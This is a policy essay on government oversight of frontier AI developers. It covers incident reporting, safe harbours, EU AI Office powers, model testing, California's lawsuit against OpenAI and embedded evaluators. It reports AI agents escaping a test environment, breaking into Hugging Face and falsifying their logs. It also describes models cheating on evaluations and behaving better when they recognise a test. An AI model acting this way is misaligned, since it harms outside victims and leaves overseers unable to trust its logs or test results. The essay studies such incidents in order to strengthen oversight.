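GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, based its September brief partly on the Hugging Face case. The right-hand column below applies each recommendation to that case.

| GovAI's recommendation | What it could have changed |
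|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Officials might have heard about the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI would have had no doubt that an event during a test could count |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Investigators would not have needed to accept OpenAI's limits on their questions |
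| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Hugging Face might have known sooner whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators could have compared the agents' falsified logs with protected copies |
| Pilot safe harbours for early and candid reports | OpenAI would have had more reason to report a suspicion before it was certain |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers could have checked their own test systems for similar weaknesses |

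Preserving data is probably the most urgent of these, because a company cannot recreate evidence it has deleted. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that in Europe, too, the information that precedes an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company notices a problem. The agents' false entries are another reason to preserve data, since developers need records that their own models cannot alter.

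Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have already agreed voluntarily to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they carry out or use the agreement. A public office that received reports directly could at least tell whether a warning had reached every developer that needed it.

### Learning from near misses

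Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the path to an accident into four stages. For example, a model's tendency to use any password it finds is a *hazard*. Running that model on a network that contains live passwords creates a *situation*. If the model then enters a hospital's records and a technician happens to disconnect it before it deletes anything, that is a *near miss*. If it deletes patients' records, that is a *harm event*. Wei and Heim count near misses and harm events as incidents, and treat the earlier stages as flaws to correct.

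Near misses are useful because they reveal the same weaknesses as accidents and are more common, though it is hard to say how much more common. Paper Notes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, an unofficial summary of the study, gives an estimate of 300 near misses for every harm event. It also cites hospital research in which 82 percent of safety events caused no injury and about 18 percent caused a minor one, or four to five harmless events per injury. The figures probably differ because people count different things as near misses, and neither is based on AI incidents.

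If frontier developers together had three harmful incidents a year, the hospital ratio would mean about 14 near misses and the higher estimate 900. An office with a small team could study 14 closely but would need automatic sorting and strict priorities to handle 900.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a near-miss category. The FRONTIER Act would cover some near misses because some of its reporting triggers don't require harm. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act explicitly includes near misses and would require a report when a serious incident was reasonably likely and was "prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer, such as a user's lack of skill or other good luck.

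This wording prevents companies from treating luck as success, but it leaves out important events. If a model got past three of a developer's four safeguards before the last one stopped it, the near-miss clause would not apply, because the developer's own protection prevented the harm. Other companies should still hear about three failures in a row. A better test would be based on how many safeguards failed and how bad the result would have been if the last one had also failed.

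Near-miss reports might have warned officials before the Hugging Face attack. If the activity that OpenAI noticed in May included attempts to gain unauthorised access, a seven-day rule would have required OpenAI to report them by 7 June at the latest, more than a month before the break-in. Officials could then have asked OpenAI what it had done to contain its agents, though they would not have known that Hugging Face was the next target.

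### Who should report, and to whom

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries where accidents can kill people or cause serious damage: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of the nine have more than independent incident databases. The best-known AI incident databases depend on volunteers and public sources. They can show broad patterns but often lack the technical details that would explain a failure.

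The older industries also collect reports from several kinds of people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, mechanics, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. One study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 percent of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. Most reports came through one central channel, but air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the total and added details to another 7 percent. An AI office that took reports only from developers would miss what cloud companies, customers and victims could see. For example, Hugging Face knew about the July attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the cause.

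SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all let members of the public file incident reports, but the offices that receive them are only required to review those from developers. A victim's report could therefore go unread. The offices could at least promise to read any report from an organisation that says an AI agent has entered its systems.

Who receives the reports affects what people are willing to put in them. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems meant for learning from those meant to hold someone responsible. They found that few systems do both, because someone who fears a fine may not describe a mistake candidly to the agency that could impose it. Pursuing both goals may require separate channels, such as a voluntary one for sharing safety information and another for complaints that can lead to an audit.

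The American texts combine incident reporting with enforcement. New York's office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, who can sue large developers for penalties. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive developers' incident reports and seek penalties themselves. Both help officials act against a reckless company, but they may also lead its lawyers to remove from a report anything the law does not require.

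### How reporting goes wrong

A company may hide an incident because it expects reporting to hurt it more than keeping quiet. Suppose an incident would bring a $1 million fine for breaking a safety framework, and hiding it would add another $1 million if officials found out. Reporting costs $1 million and hiding costs $2 million times the chance of discovery, so on fines alone the company does better to hide the incident if that chance is below 50 percent. The FRONTIER Act would allow a fine of up to $1 million for every day a report is late. If the company hid the incident for 100 days and faced the maximum fine, even a 1 percent chance of discovery would make the expected fine about $1 million, the same as for reporting.

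Fines are only part of the cost. If publicity would also cost the company $500 million in lost business, reporting the incident would cost $501 million, and hiding it would cost an average of $601 million times the chance of discovery. Reporting would make financial sense only if the company expected the chance of discovery to be at least 83 percent. Waiving the $1 million fine would hardly change that threshold, whereas keeping the report confidential would remove most of the cost of reporting. All three American texts limit public access to incident reports, which probably encourages reporting more than any reduction in penalties would. But the public may then not learn of a danger, and the office that receives the reports must decide when to warn people despite its promise of secrecy.

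Large penalties and broad definitions can also lead companies to report too much. Moran's bill gives companies seven days to report any sign, however minor, that a model is trying to deceive its evaluators, and sets penalties of up to $2 million a day. Arnold and Llerena note that METR has found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model told to update a web application took a screenshot of a fake version. A cautious company might file a separate report each time, and officials could overlook an attempted theft of model weights among thousands of reports of cheating.

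Lawmakers could match the form of a report to the seriousness of the event. Developers would send an immediate notice when a model entered an outside system, obtained its own weights or disabled monitoring. They would report ordinary cheating in a quarterly table, with counts by model and type of test and a fuller account of the worst cases. The counts would still show whether bad behaviour was increasing. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) examines reporting systems in other fields and proposes combining compulsory and voluntary reporting, which also leaves room for unforeseen events that fall outside any definition.

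A narrow definition of an incident avoids a flood of reports, but its failures are harder to notice. If California receives no reports in a year, serious events may still have occurred but fallen outside the law's definition. This will make the state's first annual summary, due from January 2027, hard to interpret.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects people from penalties if they report early and candidly. Aviation has used one since the 1970s. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can describe the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes the pilot's name and other identifying details, then adds the report to a database that airlines and regulators can search for patterns. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it may still record it, but it will not fine a pilot who filed within ten days or suspend their licence.

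The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot with another recent violation cannot use it to escape a penalty. Pilots can tell NASA about errors they might not admit to the FAA because NASA has no power to punish them.

Kolt and colleagues recommend liability protection for AI developers that might otherwise withhold information. Moran's bill would go further than the aviation system in some respects. Courts could not admit a company's report as evidence against it, and governments could not use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the information to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty, and victims could still sue if they found independent evidence. European protection is much weaker. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing,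 but the law firm act legal cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

Critics object that safe harbours excuse misconduct, and Moran's version is open to that objection because it does not require the mistake to be accidental. A developer could knowingly run a reckless experiment, report the result on time and prevent officials from using the report to punish it. A regulator that learned of a faulty safeguard from such a report might also be unable to order the company to improve the safeguard, unless the regulator could show that it was responding to a risk to national security or public safety. Lawyers could also spend years arguing over whether investigators had found a piece of evidence independently of the report.

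The comparison with aviation is also weaker for companies than for individuals. A pilot who makes a mistake is usually on the aircraft and gains nothing from the danger, but a developer may profit from skipping a safeguard while other people bear the risk. Removing names from reports also hides the source less well when there are only a handful of AI companies rather than thousands of pilots. Individual engineers are more like pilots, so protecting them is easier to justify than giving their employers immunity.

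A pilot scheme, as GovAI suggests, is therefore a reasonable way to start. The scheme could waive fines for accidental near misses that a company reports within 72 hours, as long as the company preserves the evidence and fixes the problem. It would not protect deliberate violations, repeated failures or false reports, and victims would keep their right to compensation. Companies would still have little reason to report an incident if they thought officials would never discover it otherwise, so the office would also need its own ways to find incidents.

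## Demanding documents, testing models and investigating

A developer can only report what it has noticed. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that AI companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Her officials had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A report can therefore be incomplete even when the company is honest, and a dishonest company can leave out anything that officials have no means of finding.

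The table below lists several ways governments can check reports, from the weakest power to the strongest. The middle column uses a hypothetical case in which a developer has reported a break-in by its AI agents and says its staff stopped them within an hour.

| Power | What officials could learn | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | The company's explanation, if it chooses to give one | Anyone |
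| Demand documents | Activity logs, earlier test results, and messages in which staff discussed the agents | EU AI Office; California's attorney general in an investigation |
| Test the model | Whether the model breaks into other systems when officials give it a similar task | EU AI Office by law; British and American institutes by agreement |
| Enter premises and interview staff | Whether the logs on the company's machines match the copies it sent, and what staff knew but never wrote down | National Transportation Safety Board, after a transport accident |
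| Compel testimony | Answers under oath, from people who risk prosecution for lying | National Transportation Safety Board; California's attorney general in an investigation |

Officials can sometimes get information just by asking, because a company may want good relations with them or fear bad publicity. After the Hugging Face break-in, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the office's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement wrongly states that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model involved. Officials who have only public statements to work from can easily make that mistake, and OpenAI had no legal duty to answer the officials' demands.

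### The EU AI Office's powers

The EU AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines. These powers have applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act already requires a developer to keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. Officials may hold talks with the developer before sending a request.

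If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can demand access to the model through an API (the interface software uses to send a model questions and receive answers) or by other means, including access to the source code.

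Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious risk that the tests revealed. It can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds documents, misleads officials or refuses access to a model, so a developer cannot reduce the possible fine by hiding evidence.

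In the earlier virus case, officials could demand the biologists' results. If the company sent only a reassuring summary, the AI Office could have its own virologists question the model, and the Commission could then order stronger safeguards or take the model off the European market. These steps would be straightforward for a model already on sale, but if the model were unreleased, the company could argue that the Act's exclusion for research and development applied.

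None of these articles lets officials enter a developer's offices or question its staff, although EU competition officials can do both when they suspect a cartel. The AI Office therefore depends on the company to hand over the right files, and on having enough specialists to notice if one is missing. In the months before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

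### What followed the first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August. That day, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

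Most of those companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules and to summarise their training data. Some developers of the most advanced models received a separate set of questions about security, outside evaluations and how they monitored models after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that some leading developers did not receive the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

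The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether companies had to answer. Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it replies misleadingly. But Mondaq describes requests to model developers under Article 91 as legally binding, and dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also called them binding when Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms as recipients in October. The Commission could avoid an argument by stating the duty to answer in the title.

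The AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny, a specialist site relaying a Euronews report (*EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Euronews presented the case as the first test of the new powers (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

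Both companies replied. On 6 November the AI Office sent them further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents were in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that her officials lacked an overall picture. She said the earlier requests covered general practices such as outside testing, although some press accounts tied the requests to the break-ins too.

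On her account, the AI Office did not ask how many incidents there had been until more than ten weeks after its first request. A power to demand documents is only as useful as the requests officials think to make, and asking early for a complete list of incidents would have given the Office a better basis for its later requests.

The Commission may next open a formal investigation into each company. It was planning to do so in December, or possibly January, according to anonymous sources quoted by Bloomberg and relayed in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Those sources suggested that officials could get around the research exclusion by treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during the companies' internal research. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. An investigation could worsen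 relations with Washington, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI in Washington test models that developers choose to give them. They check whether a model can break into computer systems or help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and whether users can get round its safeguards. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

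If a developer refuses a test, neither institute can fine it or delay the release. The institute's staff can tell ministers, or wait and test the public version as a customer would. But a customer normally cannot remove a model's filters, read all of its internal reasoning or see how earlier versions behaved. A developer can also agree to a test but allow too little time for it.

Even so, outside testers find problems that a company's own staff have missed. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for a user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over a user's session and impersonated that person on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. A reporting duty would not have revealed them, because OpenAI did not know about them.

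OpenAI's proposal for compulsory tests by CAISI would solve the problem of developers refusing to be tested, but CAISI would need much more than a legal mandate. In an annotated edition of OpenAI's blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the government has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers, but lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' specialists. Sharing secret intelligence with testers would also require security clearances and arrangements between agencies that do not yet exist in usable form.

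OpenAI would fill the gap by having developers help CAISI design its methods. This would be quick, but it would let companies influence the tests their own models must take. Khan notes that the government could instead acquire the skills and run evaluations itself, which might be manageable because there are only about five frontier developers. There is no agreed test for loss of control or for AI systems improving their successors, two of the dangers OpenAI wants CAISI to measure.

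Another proposal, a bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would use the Energy Department, which already works with secret weapons research. The department would have to set up standardised tests, some of them classified, within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The tests would cover dangers such as loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", in which a model pursues a hidden aim.

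### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2026 created a federal review with more secrecy and fewer written rules than either proposal. The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, to write a framework under which developers would give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House later said it would keep the framework secret.

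Participation is formally voluntary, but the government can pressure developers in other ways. De Mooy writes that in the eight weeks after the order, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved users for two weeks. About 100 organisations had approved access, and the government published no criteria for choosing them. De Mooy thinks companies probably cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. Her article is an opinion piece, but it supports ARI's complaint that the administration was holding back models without specifying its criteria.

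There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and a detailed hacking test might reveal to foreign states which software flaws American intelligence knows about. De Mooy accepts that the technical tests should be partly classified, but she objects to hiding the rules that decide which models officials review, how long a review lasts and what happens afterwards.

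Export controls show that governments can publish the criteria for a review while keeping their assessment methods secret. For decades, officials have published the encryption strength or processor performance that brings a product under control. De Mooy wants a similar public description of the AI capabilities that trigger a review, along with written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal. She also wants the government to publish the number, length and outcomes of reviews each year.

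She would let the developer release its model when time runs out, unless the government used a specific legal power to stop it. Officials then couldn't delay a model indefinitely without giving a reason. But if the office had too few testers, her rule would carry some of the same risk as OpenAI's proposed deadline.

The secrecy also limits who can benefit from a test. Days after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If government testers found that a model could disable common hospital software, state officials and hospitals might not hear about it unless federal officials decided to tell them.

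### What a test can miss

Longer access makes it more likely that officials will see rare behaviour. Suppose an unreleased model attacks an outside system in one of every 1,000 long tasks. Officials can run ten tasks at a time and each takes eight hours, so they complete 30 a day. The chance that they see at least one attack in *n* tasks is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^n

| Length of access | Tasks completed | Chance of seeing an attack |
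|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 210 | 19% |
| 14 days | 420 | 34% |
| 30 days | 900 | 59% |
| 100 days | 3,000 | 95% |

Even if officials used the full 30 days allowed by the executive order, they would miss the behaviour about two times in five. More computers would help, and so would choosing tasks that resembled past break-ins.

The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, which may not be true. Researchers have recorded models writing, in their reasoning before an answer, that they are probably being tested. If the model in this example recognised half of the tests and behaved well in those, only 450 tasks in 30 days would be informative, and the chance of seeing an attack would fall from 59 to 36 percent. Training can make the problem worse, because a developer that corrects a model only when testers catch it misbehaving may teach it to misbehave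 when it sees no sign of a test.

Testers can make their tasks look more like real work, for instance by reusing records of jobs that the developer's staff have given the model. They can also compare the test results with the developer's logs. If staff had already run 100,000 similar tasks, the logs should contain about 100 attacks, far more than officials could expect to see in their own tests. For rare behaviour, officials may therefore learn more by demanding internal logs than by testing for a month.

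Another weakness of access before release is that officials see only the version the developer plans to sell. Companies produce many versions of a model and may use some internally for months. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so a review tied to release might never have reached it. If an office could demand a list of the models in internal use, it could choose which ones to test instead of waiting for the developer to offer one.

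### The FRONTIER Act and the crash investigators

The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials incident reports but few ways to follow them up. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives gives them no power to issue subpoenas (legal orders to produce documents or give evidence), question staff, enter premises or test models. Large developers would have to name a contact for official inquiries, but the bill does not require the contact to answer.

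The Under Secretary could add questions to the incident form by regulation, but that requires public notice and comment, and the questions would be general ones for every developer. This would not help an official who wanted to see one company's logs for one weekend in July.

The bill is stronger for the largest developers, which must hire licensed private verifiers. Officials could demand a verifier's unredacted report and the material behind it, and could order a new assessment after an incident. They might then obtain the important logs, if the verifier had collected them. Large developers below the top tier need only a yearly compliance audit, and the bill is inconsistent about whether officials may see the unredacted audit. The laboratory with no revenue in the earlier example would have neither a verifier nor an audit.

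Federal lawyers could sue a developer that broke the reporting rules and obtain documents through the court, but they would first need grounds to suspect a violation. An emergency order under the bill would require the commerce secretary to set out the facts that showed an imminent catastrophe, and to defend them at a hearing if the company asked for one, but the secretary would have no power to collect those facts from the company. The subpoena power in the Defense Production Act is for national defence, not routine accident inquiries.

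In American aviation, NASA collects pilots' confidential reports, but a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. The board, an independent federal agency, can enter accident sites, examine wreckage and records, test equipment, subpoena documents and witnesses, and put witnesses under oath.

The board cannot fine anyone, and nobody can use its accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This gives companies less reason to obstruct an investigation, although the published findings can still hurt them. Airlines and manufacturers usually take part because they know the aircraft best, but the board decides the probable cause and recommends changes.

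A similar board for AI could carry out the independent investigations that GovAI recommends, but it would need two powers that matter less in aviation. An aircraft crash is usually public and leaves wreckage, whereas an AI incident may be known only inside the company and leave evidence only on its computers. The board would therefore need the power to open an inquiry based on a tip or a confidential report, and the power to order a company to preserve its logs within hours.

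Investigators can do useful work without subpoenas if companies cooperate. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the federal government created in 2022 and modeled on the transportation board, had no power to compel evidence. But in 2024 it published a severe report on the failures at Microsoft that had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. Companies that saw that report might hesitate to volunteer evidence to the next inquiry.

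### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has gone further than the federal government, using laws that were not written for AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026 and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community.

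The suit alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping their testing environment before the attack, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw the tests. Bonta said the break-in was "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also said that OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information about dozens of the others, according to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

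OpenAI replied that since the break-in it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address its models' behaviour. It said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The figure of 80 also depends on what counts as an incident, since an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website is very different from one that breaks into a company.

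Other states have used similar laws against AI companies. In June Florida sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, with claims that included deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

General laws can cover conduct that a reporting statute leaves out. California's emergency office had said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold in SB 53, but Bonta could investigate it without showing that it was a critical safety incident. His office can subpoena documents and witnesses during an investigation, and in a lawsuit each side can demand evidence from the other. The FRONTIER Act would probably still allow such suits, because it preserves state laws that apply to businesses generally. But OpenAI could argue that a court order changing how it tests models would impose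 the kind of new obligation on AI developers that the bill forbids.

A lawsuit is a slow way to learn about a danger. Bonta filed his four months after the break-in, and OpenAI may contest his demands for evidence for many more months. OpenAI's lawyers also have a strong incentive to admit as little as possible. Because the state is seeking civil penalties and a court order to change OpenAI's practices, its inquiry must focus on proving a violation. The evidence needed for that may differ from what other developers need to know to avoid the same mistake.

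California's emergency office could obtain much of this information sooner if the legislature amended SB 53 to require developers to report all serious unauthorised access by a model, and let the office demand the logs behind any report. In the week after a break-in, the office could then ask the developer for a list of earlier incidents and compare it with what victims and journalists had found. If the two did not match, the attorney general would have a reason to investigate while the records still existed.

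## Auditors and inspectors inside the companies

Someone working inside a company can find problems that an official demanding documents might not think to ask about, such as a monitoring system that staff switched off to speed up a training run. Lawmakers have three main ways to give an outsider this kind of access, or something close to it. The table uses the FRONTIER Act's terms for audits and verification, and ordinary American practice for inspectors.

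| | Annual outside audit | Continuing verification | Resident inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the checker | A private firm that the developer chooses | A private organisation that the government licenses and the developer chooses | The government |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | The government, often through fees on the industry |
| What the checker sees | Records, staff and systems needed for a yearly review | Similar material, with continuing access | Daily work, meetings and almost any document |
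| Whom the checker must tell | The developer, which sends officials a redacted report | The government and the developer at the same time | The inspector's own agency |

In the virus case, an annual auditor would check whether the company had applied the safeguards it had promised in its framework. A verification organisation would also judge whether those safeguards were strong enough. A resident inspector might hear about the result at the biologists' weekly meeting. If the result came at a random point in the year, the next annual audit would be six months away on average.

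### Annual audits

California dropped compulsory audits when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, but Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers nationwide to undergo independent audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to give the auditor timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill in September, including outside audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind.

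A company might welcome this audit because it measures the company against its own promises. Khan makes this criticism in her annotated edition of OpenAI's blueprint, which also proposes annual audits. Confirming that a developer followed its framework does not show that its public reports are complete or that it had good reasons for its redactions.

The FRONTIER Act also lets developers forbid auditors from taking notes or copying documents. This makes sense for security, since an auditor's laptop could be easier to steal from than the company's network. But an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a critical finding that the company later disputed. Officials could solve this by having the company keep the auditor's notes in a sealed archive on its premises.

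Two California bills from the 2025–26 session dealt with AI auditors. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed a state register of auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. A register alone would do little for frontier safety, because SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. This would have given them a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier.

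### Licensed verification organisations

The FRONTIER Act would add a second check for very large developers, probably about five companies. Each would have to retain an *independent verification organisation*, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to assess developers' safety practices. The organisation would report at least every six months. If it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to send a supplemental report within seven days. It would also have to refer imminent dangers to the Commerce Secretary.

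The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would carry out any recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. A developer that refused access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. Reports would have to describe any material limit on what the verifier could see.

Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a legislature can revise a fixed test. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, values the expertise and capacity of private specialists. Both arguments have merit, given the shortage of government staff described earlier.

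The weakness is the standard verifiers would apply. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $5 billion a year and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the yearly chance of disaster at one in 10,000 gets an expected loss of $100 million a year and approves the safeguards. Another who puts it at one in 100 gets $10 billion and rejects them, and nobody has the data to show which estimate is right.

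The developer could then shop around for a lenient verifier. If five licensed verifiers each had an independent 20 percent chance of accepting a weak framework, one assigned at random by officials would accept it 20 percent of the time. A developer that could sound out all five before choosing would have about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of finding at least one that would accept it. The bill's verification section lets the developer choose its verifier and does not limit how often it may switch.

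The bill includes some protection against lenient verifiers. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the fault and recommended a sufficient correction. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The main penalty for carelessness would therefore be the loss of the licence, probably after the damage had occurred.

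Verification would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire someone. Even if officials issued that licence on the day they finished the rules, developers could take until about 18 months after the bill became law to hire anyone. Khan thinks a government team could be faster and more independent.

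### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed his company to admitting *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same that day.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives technical reasons for placing evaluators inside the companies. Tests just before release come too late for problems that arise earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how the company operates, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model, which a tester with access only to the model cannot check. Apollo is an evaluator and wants this work, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

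The companies have admitted several organisations since then.

| Evaluator and host | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Publishes the results of its risk assessments |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Standards for reporting still unsettled in October |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential details |
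| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Terms not settled in the announcement |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but evaluators can read that material and give the public their conclusions.

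OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the fourth being Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but says that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each assessor what OpenAI thinks the assessment needs, whereas an employee can follow a suspicion from one project to another. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under September's White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz is a commentator who wants stronger oversight, but the published terms support his criticism, although METR can at least set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing.

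Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much an outside group's freedom to publish can depend on the host company. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but it may not ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If, for example, an engineer tells them that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, they may publish this only once OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may report the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions.

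That is a useful safeguard against silence, but readers still would not learn about the weekend. Officials would see the same redacted report as everyone else unless a law or an agreement gave them more. A monitoring office could ask for the full version as a condition of relying on these assessments.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants and in banks

Governments have kept inspectors close to dangerous or fragile businesses for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. They have offices on site, watch operations, check maintenance work, and can call in specialists from elsewhere in the agency. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on LessWrong, counts 54 American plants, which implies at least 108 resident inspectors.

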